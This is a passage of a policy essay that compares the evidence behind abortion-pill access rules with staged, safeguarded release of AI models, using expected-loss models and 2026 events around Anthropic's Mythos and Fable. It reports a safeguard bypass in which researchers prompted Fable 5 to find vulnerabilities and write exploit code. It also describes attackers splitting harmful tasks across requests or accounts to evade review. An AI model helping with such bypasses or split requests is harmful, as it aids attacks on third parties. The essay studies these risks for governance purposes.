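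Other replies deny that early abortion harms the fetus in the relevant sense. Bonnie Steinbock argues that a being needs consciousness to have any interests, and early abortions happen before consciousness develops. McMahan argues that a future good matters to someone now only to the extent that they are psychologically connected to their future self, and an early fetus has no such connection. If either is right, early abortion can harm only the patient, and premise 4 describes it correctly.

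Amy Berg argues that if every fetus were a full moral person, miscarriage, which ends at least a tenth of pregnancies, would be the greatest public health crisis we face, and it does not seem to be. *Anti-abortionist Action Theory and the Asymmetry between Spontaneous and Induced Abortions* (2023) defends the view that induced abortion is worse than miscarriage, partly by treating the limits of human control over fertility as valuable in themselves.

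Dan Moller argues that even someone who has rejected every argument against abortion may have reasoned badly, and that the chance of committing a grave wrong is a strong reason not to take the risk. He allows that the burdens of continuing a pregnancy may outweigh this reason. Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson deny that purely moral risk gives any reason to refrain. A developer who is unsure whether a model could help to start an epidemic could not use their reply to dismiss the risk, because that uncertainty is about facts rather than morality.

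Since philosophers have not settled these questions, the comparison with AI can use premise 4 only for the patient's own medical risk.

### Victims who accepted nothing

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds strong evidence of AI-related cyberattacks and fraud that have caused substantial harm. The victims get no benefit from the attacker's use of the model, and nobody gives them a form to sign or a list of warning signs. Some never learn that AI was involved, or that anything happened.

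Official reports of cybercrime probably miss most of the damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites $16.6 billion in losses reported to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation in 2024, and an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide. The two figures can't be used to calculate the share of losses that gets reported, because they differ in scope and the global one includes spending on defence. Neither figure separates out the part due to AI.

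Compensation can partly make up for missing consent. Drivers don't ask pedestrians to accept the risk of an accident, but insurance can pay those who are injured. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI is a long way from that arrangement. In March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies whose price didn't account for the risk. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for disasters above $50 billion. Victims also can't claim compensation if they can't trace the harm to whoever caused it.

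Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also treats consent as relevant. It says Claude should respect a user's decision to do something legal but very dangerous, and should give less weight to a possible harm that the user has accepted if nobody else is at risk. It treats severity, reversibility and the number of people affected as separate considerations.

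### Harm that cannot be reversed

Third-party harm, irreversible harm and harm that builds up over many uses often occur together in AI misuse, but they can also occur separately.

| Example | Falls on someone who did not accept it | Irreversible | Needs many uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage after an early abortion (the patient's harm only) | No | Rarely | No |
| A student learns a wrong formula from a chatbot | No | No | No |
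| An agent cancels a stranger's hotel booking | Yes | No | No |
| An adult dies after following advice on a risky hobby | No | Yes | No |
| A long series of answers helps a thief publish medical records | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cancelled booking harms a third party, but an apology and a refund may be enough to put it right. Nobody can make published medical records secret again. A company can restore a damaged server from a backup, but the thief still has the copied data.

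Among the most severe risks, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes catastrophes that threaten huge populations but allow eventual recovery from those that allow none. It is reasonable to leave an abortion patient at home because emergency care is available. If no later response could repair the damage from using an AI model, a safeguard has to work before or during that use, and promising to investigate afterwards is not enough.

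### Requests that combine

One patient's abortion does not make another's more dangerous, so doubling the number of patients would about double the number of complications without changing each patient's risk. A contaminated batch would be an exception, which is why regulators control medicine quality.

AI requests can combine. *Claude's Constitution* warns that users may split a harmful task into innocuous-seeming pieces. Anterola and colleagues' model of a cyberattack shows how much such pieces can add up to. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, given that the earlier ones worked:

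P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an unaided attacker has a 50 percent chance at each. The whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). If a model's help raises each chance to 80 percent, the attack succeeds about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). Each answer makes its own step 1.6 times as likely to succeed, and together the answers make the whole attack about ten times as likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.

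A reviewer who rated the answers separately might reasonably approve all five. Reviewing the whole account would help, but an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or developers' models.

The effects of separate uses can also add up without anyone planning it. Anthropic worries that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, even if each conversation seemed harmless. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments of the large models behind AI products, so one faulty update could also cause trouble for many users at once.

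### Expected loss over a billion uses

Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from a type of attack by multiplying three quantities:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The same formula works for ordinary use if N is the number of uses and P is the chance that a use causes harm.

Take two imaginary services, each used a billion times. All the figures are invented.

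| | Frequent small harm | Rare enormous harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Loss per event | $10 | $100 billion |
| Expected events | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Expected total loss | $10 million | $100 billion |
| Expected loss per use | 1 cent | $100 |

The second service causes harm a million times less often, but its expected loss is 10,000 times greater.

For the first service, a low rate of harm is enough to decide the question because each harm is known to be small. A sample of 100,000 uses would contain about 100 harmful events, enough to estimate the rate fairly well. The total loss over a billion uses would almost certainly be close to $10 million. If users bear that loss themselves and knew about it beforehand, there is little reason to supervise them.

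For the second service, even a perfect record would prove little. The chance of a billion uses without a disaster is

(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 37%

By the 3/n rule, that clean record would rule out only disaster rates above 3 in a billion, so the expected loss could still be as high as $300 per use. To match the first service's expected loss of 1 cent per use, the chance of disaster would have to be 1 in 10 trillion. Showing this from experience alone would take about 30 trillion uses with no disaster.

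Testing before release has the same limitation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Their method can forecast some rare failures at up to a thousand times the scale of the test. A test with 1,000 queries could inform a forecast for a million, which is still far fewer than deployed models process in a day.

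The size of the loss is uncertain too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) considers damage per attack likely to be fat-tailed, meaning rare catastrophes contribute much of the expected harm. Experts find the size and likelihood of such events hard to judge, so decision-makers may prefer an estimate of the chance that losses exceed a given amount. In the second service, that chance is about 63 percent for any amount below $100 billion, which is more informative than the average loss.

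Nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe per use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The survey's examples of catastrophe included more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in damage. These estimates are beliefs about AI as a whole, so they can't provide a rate for general access. They do suggest that $100 billion is not an absurd loss to use in the example.

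The recent record shows how a falling rate can accompany growing harm. Trout and colleagues report that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Over two years, incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent:

(2 / 4.5)² ≈ 0.2

But the number of incidents quadrupled, and the worst losses per incident seem to have risen. In 2022, a typical story was an airline chatbot inventing a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated claims, which the company blamed for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. Trout and colleagues consider their data too noisy for strong conclusions.

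Vetting would also be worth far more for the second imaginary service than for the first. Anterola and colleagues use a multiplier for the way a developer releases a model. It is 1 for public access through an API, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. Suppose vetting has a multiplier of 0.1 and costs $1 per use, or $1 billion in total. It would save $9 million for the first service, far less than it costs, and an expected $90 billion for the second. The real multiplier is unknown, and it would be closer to 1 if attackers could easily switch to an open model.

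### Ordinary uses with bounded harm

Most people use a general-access model for things like drafting a letter or studying for an exam. A user can rewrite a clumsy letter, and a student can check a doubtful explanation in a textbook. The user gets the benefit, bears most of the harm and can usually repair it. These uses resemble the medical low tier, and the possibility that someone else will misuse the same model for an attack is a poor reason to require supervision of a student who uses it as a tutor.

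*Claude's Constitution* applies similar reasoning to individual requests. It gives the example of 1,000 users asking which household chemicals are dangerous to combine. A few may mean harm, but the information is easy to find and useful for safety, so answering is probably fine. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others.

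"Drafting" is still too broad a category to treat as safe, because it includes writing a message that tricks someone into revealing a password. Private conversations can also lead to serious harm. Trout and colleagues describe a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies and mention that the people harmed were young. A child's acceptance of a risk counts for much less than an adult's, and no later treatment can reverse a death.

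Premise 4 therefore holds for particular uses of a model, but not for everything a general-access model could do. A developer can offer the ordinary uses without supervision if its safeguards block the catastrophic ones. In the invented example, the safeguards would have to stop 9,999 out of every 10,000 disasters to reduce the expected loss from $100 billion to the $10 million expected from small mistakes.

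## How tier boundaries are moved, and how long evidence lasts

Premise 5 is that evidence gathered now will hold for later cases. Regulators and developers rely on this premise whenever they relax a rule, because the people newly allowed into the lower tier are later cases. The premise may fail for AI models, since a safeguard that stops dangerous requests to one model may not stop them in the next. WHO and the FDA moved their boundaries for abortion pills over years, while Anthropic and the US government moved the boundaries around a single family of models several times between April and October 2026.

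### WHO's upgrade between 2015 and 2022

In 2015, WHO used the weaker word "suggest" for two of the three tasks of self-management, taking the medicines and judging the outcome. It allowed the third, self-assessment of eligibility, "only in the context of rigorous research". For the 2022 guideline, WHO reviewed the evidence on each task again and changed all three to "recommend".

The research-only condition was in effect a request for studies, but researchers had produced few by the time of the update. WHO therefore made its largest change on the task with the weakest evidence. Its panel discussed women who have regular periods, know the date of their last one and have a validated tool to help them, and concluded that women with the necessary information can judge their own eligibility. That is a reasonable judgement about feasibility, but the recommendation also covers people who do not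 meet those conditions.

WHO applied its evidence to countries and weeks of pregnancy that the studies had barely covered, but it was stricter about drugs. Its recommendation covers misoprostol with or without mifepristone. Although the patients and tasks would have been the same, the recommendation does not cover misoprostol with letrozole, because the studies under review had not assessed that combination.

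### US rules from 2000 to 2023

The FDA took four years to review mifepristone before approving it in 2000. Reviews of 27 other new drugs approved that year averaged 15.6 months, according to Ramachandran and Morten (2026) in *Politics, Science, and the Future of FDA Drug Regulation*. *Mifepristone, preemption, and public health federalism* describes the unusual conditions attached to the approval. Only physicians could dispense the drug, and they had to attest that they could date a pregnancy, diagnose an ectopic one and arrange surgery or a transfusion. The patient had to take the drug in front of the physician.

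The first label limited use to the first 49 days of pregnancy. *Mifepristone*, a retrospective by researchers who ran the first large US trial, reports results that fit this limit. Among 2,121 women, treatment succeeded for 92 percent of those under 49 days, 83 percent in the next week and 77 percent in the week after. The share who needed hospital care, surgery or intravenous fluids rose from 2 to 4 percent.

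Opponents objected from the start. *FDA preemption of conflicting state drug regulation and the looming battle* describes a 2002 petition in which an association of anti-abortion obstetricians asked the FDA to suspend distribution of the drug. The obstetricians argued that the trial data were inadequate and that the FDA should not have allowed use without an ultrasound scan.

The best account of what happened next is Dilek, Rosen and colleagues' *The US Food and Drug Administration's Regulation of Mifepristone* (JAMA, 2026). It identifies five main decisions in 5,239 pages of FDA documents from 2011 to 2023, obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Contemporary OB/GYN's *FDA document review details evidence-based oversight of mifepristone* (2026) summarises the documented reasons for these decisions.

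| Date | Decision | Reasons in the FDA's files |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Carry the existing restrictions over into a REMS | A new law had created the REMS system |
| 2013 | Keep the REMS | Safety unchanged, but few clinicians knew the treatment, and distribution was a concern |
| 2016 | Extend the label to 70 days and relax several conditions | Published studies and 16 years of safety data |
| 2021 (April) | Stop enforcing in-person dispensing during the pandemic | Telemedicine could achieve the goals of counselling and documentation |
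| 2021 (after a full review) | End in-person dispensing and certify pharmacies instead, which took effect in 2023 | No new safety concerns, and extensive published evidence |

The 2013 review is the most direct test of premise 5. FDA staff found that the drug's overall safety profile had not changed in six or seven years, so the earlier evidence had held up, but they recommended keeping the restrictions. A regulator can have lasting evidence and still leave a boundary where it is. WHO's treatment of eligibility is an example of the reverse.

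The 2016 decision shows that evidence about mifepristone can go out of date when the way the drug is used changes. The molecule was the same as in 2000, but the new label changed the doses as well as the gestational limit. In the first US trial, treatment succeeded for 77 percent of women in the ninth week. In the six-clinic trial described earlier, which used a newer regimen, the figure was 93.5 percent. The trials differed in other ways too, so the regimen may not explain the whole gap, but anyone still using the old failure rates would have set the limit too low.

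### Changing several rules at once

The 2016 changes also cut the required office visits from three to one and let nurse practitioners and other qualified non-physicians prescribe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medication Abortion* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later faulted the FDA for not considering the combined effect of these changes. The FDA and the manufacturer Danco replied that the law did not require a study under the exact conditions of use.

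The court had identified a real gap, because changes that are safe separately can be less safe together. But even three yes-or-no changes produce eight combinations, and a regulator that had to test each one would rarely change anything. A regulator can more practically make the changes and watch the results closely.

Until 2016, the FDA required mifepristone prescribers to report hospitalisations, transfusions and other serious events to the manufacturer. It then required them to report only deaths, so a later fall in reported transfusions could mean safer treatment or fewer reports. A lower court thought the agency had probably acted unlawfully by relying on its adverse-event data without accounting for this change. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the doctors who had brought the case had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether that criticism was right.

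Drug companies don't always supply the follow-up evidence they owe. Ramachandran and Morten cite a government investigation of 49 REMS programmes, which found that nearly half of the companies' assessments lacked some of the information the FDA had requested. Fewer than a fifth of the programmes met all their goals.

Dilek and colleagues conclude that agency scientists mostly determined the policy on mifepristone. Ramachandran and Morten point to two exceptions in the same documents, in 2015–2016 and 2020, when political appointees overruled the staff and kept a restriction that the staff considered unnecessary. The documents are good evidence of the reasons officials recorded, but they can't establish that the officials were right about safety.

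### The dispute since 2025

In September 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and FDA Commissioner Martin Makary announced a new safety study of the drug. They were answering a letter from 22 state attorneys general. They said that earlier decisions had lacked "adequate consideration" and that recent studies had raised concerns. KFF's *The Latest on Medication Abortion Access* (2026) notes that one of their sources was a report from an anti-abortion organisation, which KFF calls methodologically flawed. (This is the insurance-claims analysis discussed earlier.)

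Kennedy and Makary think the FDA misjudged the old evidence or that better evidence now exists. Neither reason is that mifepristone has changed, so if they are right, the FDA's earlier conclusion was wrong from the start rather than out of date.

Louisiana sued in October 2025 to overturn the 2023 rules. Its case is partly about state authority, since patients can receive pills by post despite the state's abortion ban. Even a perfect safety study would not resolve that complaint. The Family Research Council (2026), a conservative Christian group, filed a brief that focuses on the risk of harm from other people. The group argues that clinicians should screen a woman alone and in private, which a video call can't guarantee, and that someone could obtain pills by post and use them to harm another person. It also dismisses the JAMA study as a rehash of the FDA's own positions.

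On the other side, Ramachandran and Morten argue that the internal documents contradict the charge of inadequate consideration. They want agency scientists to lead the new review, preferably with a public meeting of outside experts, and they want the FDA to publish its evidence without waiting for information requests. Some supporters of abortion rights think even the current rules are medically unnecessary. A federal court in Hawaii partly agreed, holding that the FDA had not adequately justified the remaining restrictions, but a court in Washington State found the same restrictions reasonable.

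The Louisiana district court thought the state was likely to win, but left the rules in place while the FDA finished its review. The Fifth Circuit then suspended remote prescribing and dispensing. In May 2026 the Supreme Court paused that suspension while the case continues, with Justices Alito and Thomas dissenting, so patients can still get the drug by mail. The FDA was defending a rule that it was also reconsidering. Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail* reports that the agency and the manufacturers warned that bringing back in-person dispensing would disrupt the review and "threaten chaos".

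In the latest timetable, given in a court filing of 7 October, the FDA expected to complete the study by mid-December, report by March 2027, and then decide whether to change the rules (ABC News, *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue*, 2026). Law360's *FDA Expects Mifepristone Safety Review Results By March* suggests that the separate review of remote dispensing could take longer. Abortion opponents condemned the delay. In September, a Fifth Circuit panel questioned whether Louisiana could sue, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

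The FDA's method may not settle the dispute. In February the agency promised a "well-controlled study with adequate statistical power", in a statement quoted by the Center for Reproductive Rights (2026). The October filing describes "statistical data mining" of injury reports and insurance data to find unknown safety concerns. Data mining can reveal unexpected side effects, but it also produces false alarms. If analysts tested 200 possible side effects at the usual 5 percent threshold, without correcting for the number of tests, about 10 would look significant even if the drug caused none of them. The dispute is mainly about whether remote dispensing increases complications that doctors already know about. Answering that requires a direct comparison of patients, which EPPC's claims analysis also lacked.

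### Mythos and Fable from April to October 2026

Anthropic's boundaries moved much faster, and different kinds of evidence lay behind the moves.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access | Main evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 partners get Mythos Preview | Anthropic's tests of its hacking ability |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations may join | Partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws |
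| 9 June | Fable 5 opens to the public, and partners get Mythos 5 | Thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards |
| 12 June | Both models go offline | Amazon's report of a way around Fable's safeguards |
| 26 June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5 | Government approval after two weeks of talks |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | A new classifier, which government researchers tested |
| October | More security teams can apply for Mythos 5.1 | The partners' results, and checks on each applicant |

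The April restriction has some outside support. Epoch AI, a research group, collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits, but found the practical gain in discovering new flaws less clear.

The evidence for giving more partners access was mostly about benefits. Ten thousand flaws are a good reason to let more defenders use the model, but that count doesn't measure how often a partner's account might leak or an employee might misuse it. The FDA's files are mostly about harms, with years of data on deaths and serious reactions.

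In May, Anthropic reported "swift progress" on safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that general release of Mythos-level abilities would need safeguards that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had yet built. Fable 5 came out a week later. The most likely explanation for this apparent inconsistency is that Anthropic wanted safeguards both strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, but for Fable accepted less precision to get the strength.

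### The withdrawal in June

The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It prohibited access by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government did not specify the security concern in its letter and had presented its evidence only verbally.

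The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities when given the same task. All eight models the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

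If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the order didn't convince some outside experts either. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, as saying that almost nobody in the industry believed the order had a factual basis.

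Officials still had reason to check quickly. Only safeguards kept Mythos's hacking abilities from the public, and researchers had found a way around part of them within three days. Officials could not know at once whether the bypass was narrow. But the need to investigate doesn't by itself justify withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people. US law requires that access restrictions in a REMS be proportionate to a specific serious risk and not unduly burden patients. No similar test applied in June. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

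Mythos 5 came back before Fable even though it has fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could approve a short list of organisations to use it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. On the same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers. Louisiana is asking for a similar fallback in medicine: it wants patients to return to in-person care while courts and regulators consider the risk of remote care.

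Fable returned after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* calls the outcome an 18-day standoff that ended with a single filter. The 99 percent figure is good evidence about one technique, but it can't be used to estimate how well the classifier would block one that nobody has found yet.

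### Why evidence about a model goes out of date

The FDA could combine 16 years of safety data because mifepristone stayed the same. But Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 in June, then moved to Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. The English and Welsh cohort study covered six months of cases and allowed another six weeks before data extraction. A study of Mythos on that schedule would have run from early April to late November and spanned four models.

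Versions of a model can differ greatly. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rediscovered 78.3 percent of the known software vulnerabilities in one test and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent, so the share missed fell by about half in roughly two months. A study showing that vetted users did little harm with 5.1 would be relevant to 5.2 but could not be applied to it unchanged.

A simple model shows what this does to a safety record. Suppose each version has n uses before the next one replaces it. Suppose also that evidence keeps a fraction w of its value each time the version changes. The total evidence that applies to the current version is then at most

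n + wn + w²n + … = n / (1 − w)

For an unchanged drug, w is close to 1 and the evidence keeps growing. If w is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2n, however many years the developer collects data. With a million uses per version and no serious event, the 3/n rule could then never exclude a rate below

3 / 2,000,000 ≈ 1 in 670,000

Raising w to 0.9 would improve this to about 1 in 3.3 million. Nobody has measured w for any model, and it surely differs between kinds of evidence. Data on whether an identity check catches forged documents should remain useful when the model changes, but data on how the model responds to vague instructions may not.

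Attackers can also make evidence obsolete while the model stays the same, because they learn from failed attempts and share methods that work, whereas pregnancy does not adapt to mifepristone. A classifier that blocked nearly every attack in July might do worse in December against the same population of users.

Evidence that a restriction is needed can also go out of date. Restricting Mythos to vetted users prevents less harm once attackers can get equal help elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in September, about five months after Mythos Preview appeared, although the two companies' measures aren't directly comparable.

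Anthropic is drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, a scale for scoring bypasses. It scores a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The first score falls as rival models improve, so a bypass that justified an emergency response in June might need only a routine fix a year later.

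### Whether staged release supplies evidence quickly enough

A defender of current practice can reply that old evidence matters less if developers release each model in stages, starting with a few trusted users and widening access if the results are good. The evidence then always comes from the current model.

The events of June partly support this. Amazon's researchers found a weakness within days, and Anthropic had a fix in place for all users less than three weeks later. A drug manufacturer can't repair pills that are already in patients' homes. Anthropic also followed better practice on monitoring than the FDA did. It increased monitoring when it widened access, by requiring 30-day data retention for Fable, whereas the FDA reduced adverse-event reporting when it relaxed the rules in 2016.

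But the early stages leave out the people who matter most for misuse. Project Glasswing partners had to meet security requirements before they got access, so a clean record among them is weak evidence about strangers. The number of partners was also small. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is malicious. Even if Anthropic had chosen 200 users at random, the chance of including no malicious user would have been

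0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

The Swedish trial of starting later abortions at home did not have this problem, because it enrolled the kind of patients who would use the service afterwards.

Some harms also take too long to appear. If a version stays current for T days, has u uses per day, and its harms take d days to come to light, then the number of uses that can inform a decision before the next version is about

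u × (T − d)

Mythos 5.1 was current for roughly 70 days. If researchers find a weakness in three days, the developer has plenty of time to learn from it while the version is still current. But Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and at that speed a version would be out of date before its developer learned of anything it had done. With medication abortion, the delay hardly matters, because most complications appear within weeks and the drug stays in use for decades.

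A developer could respond by making each stage at least as long as the delay it expects, but this would hurt defenders who are waiting for access. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need advanced cyber tools. It has described the restricted period as a window for defenders to fix flaws before such models reach attackers, but rivals may release similar models in the meantime. If the window is short, denying most defenders access for another two months could do more harm than the extra evidence prevents.

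Staging also doesn't fully restart with each new model. The verification programme that Anthropic expanded in October covers future models as well as current ones, so an approved security team could move from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2 without a new trial period. Anthropic's evidence about the team is probably still good a month later, but its evidence about what the model does when the team uses it comes from the previous version. Anthropic would have to test the new version on similar work to know whether the same terms are still safe.
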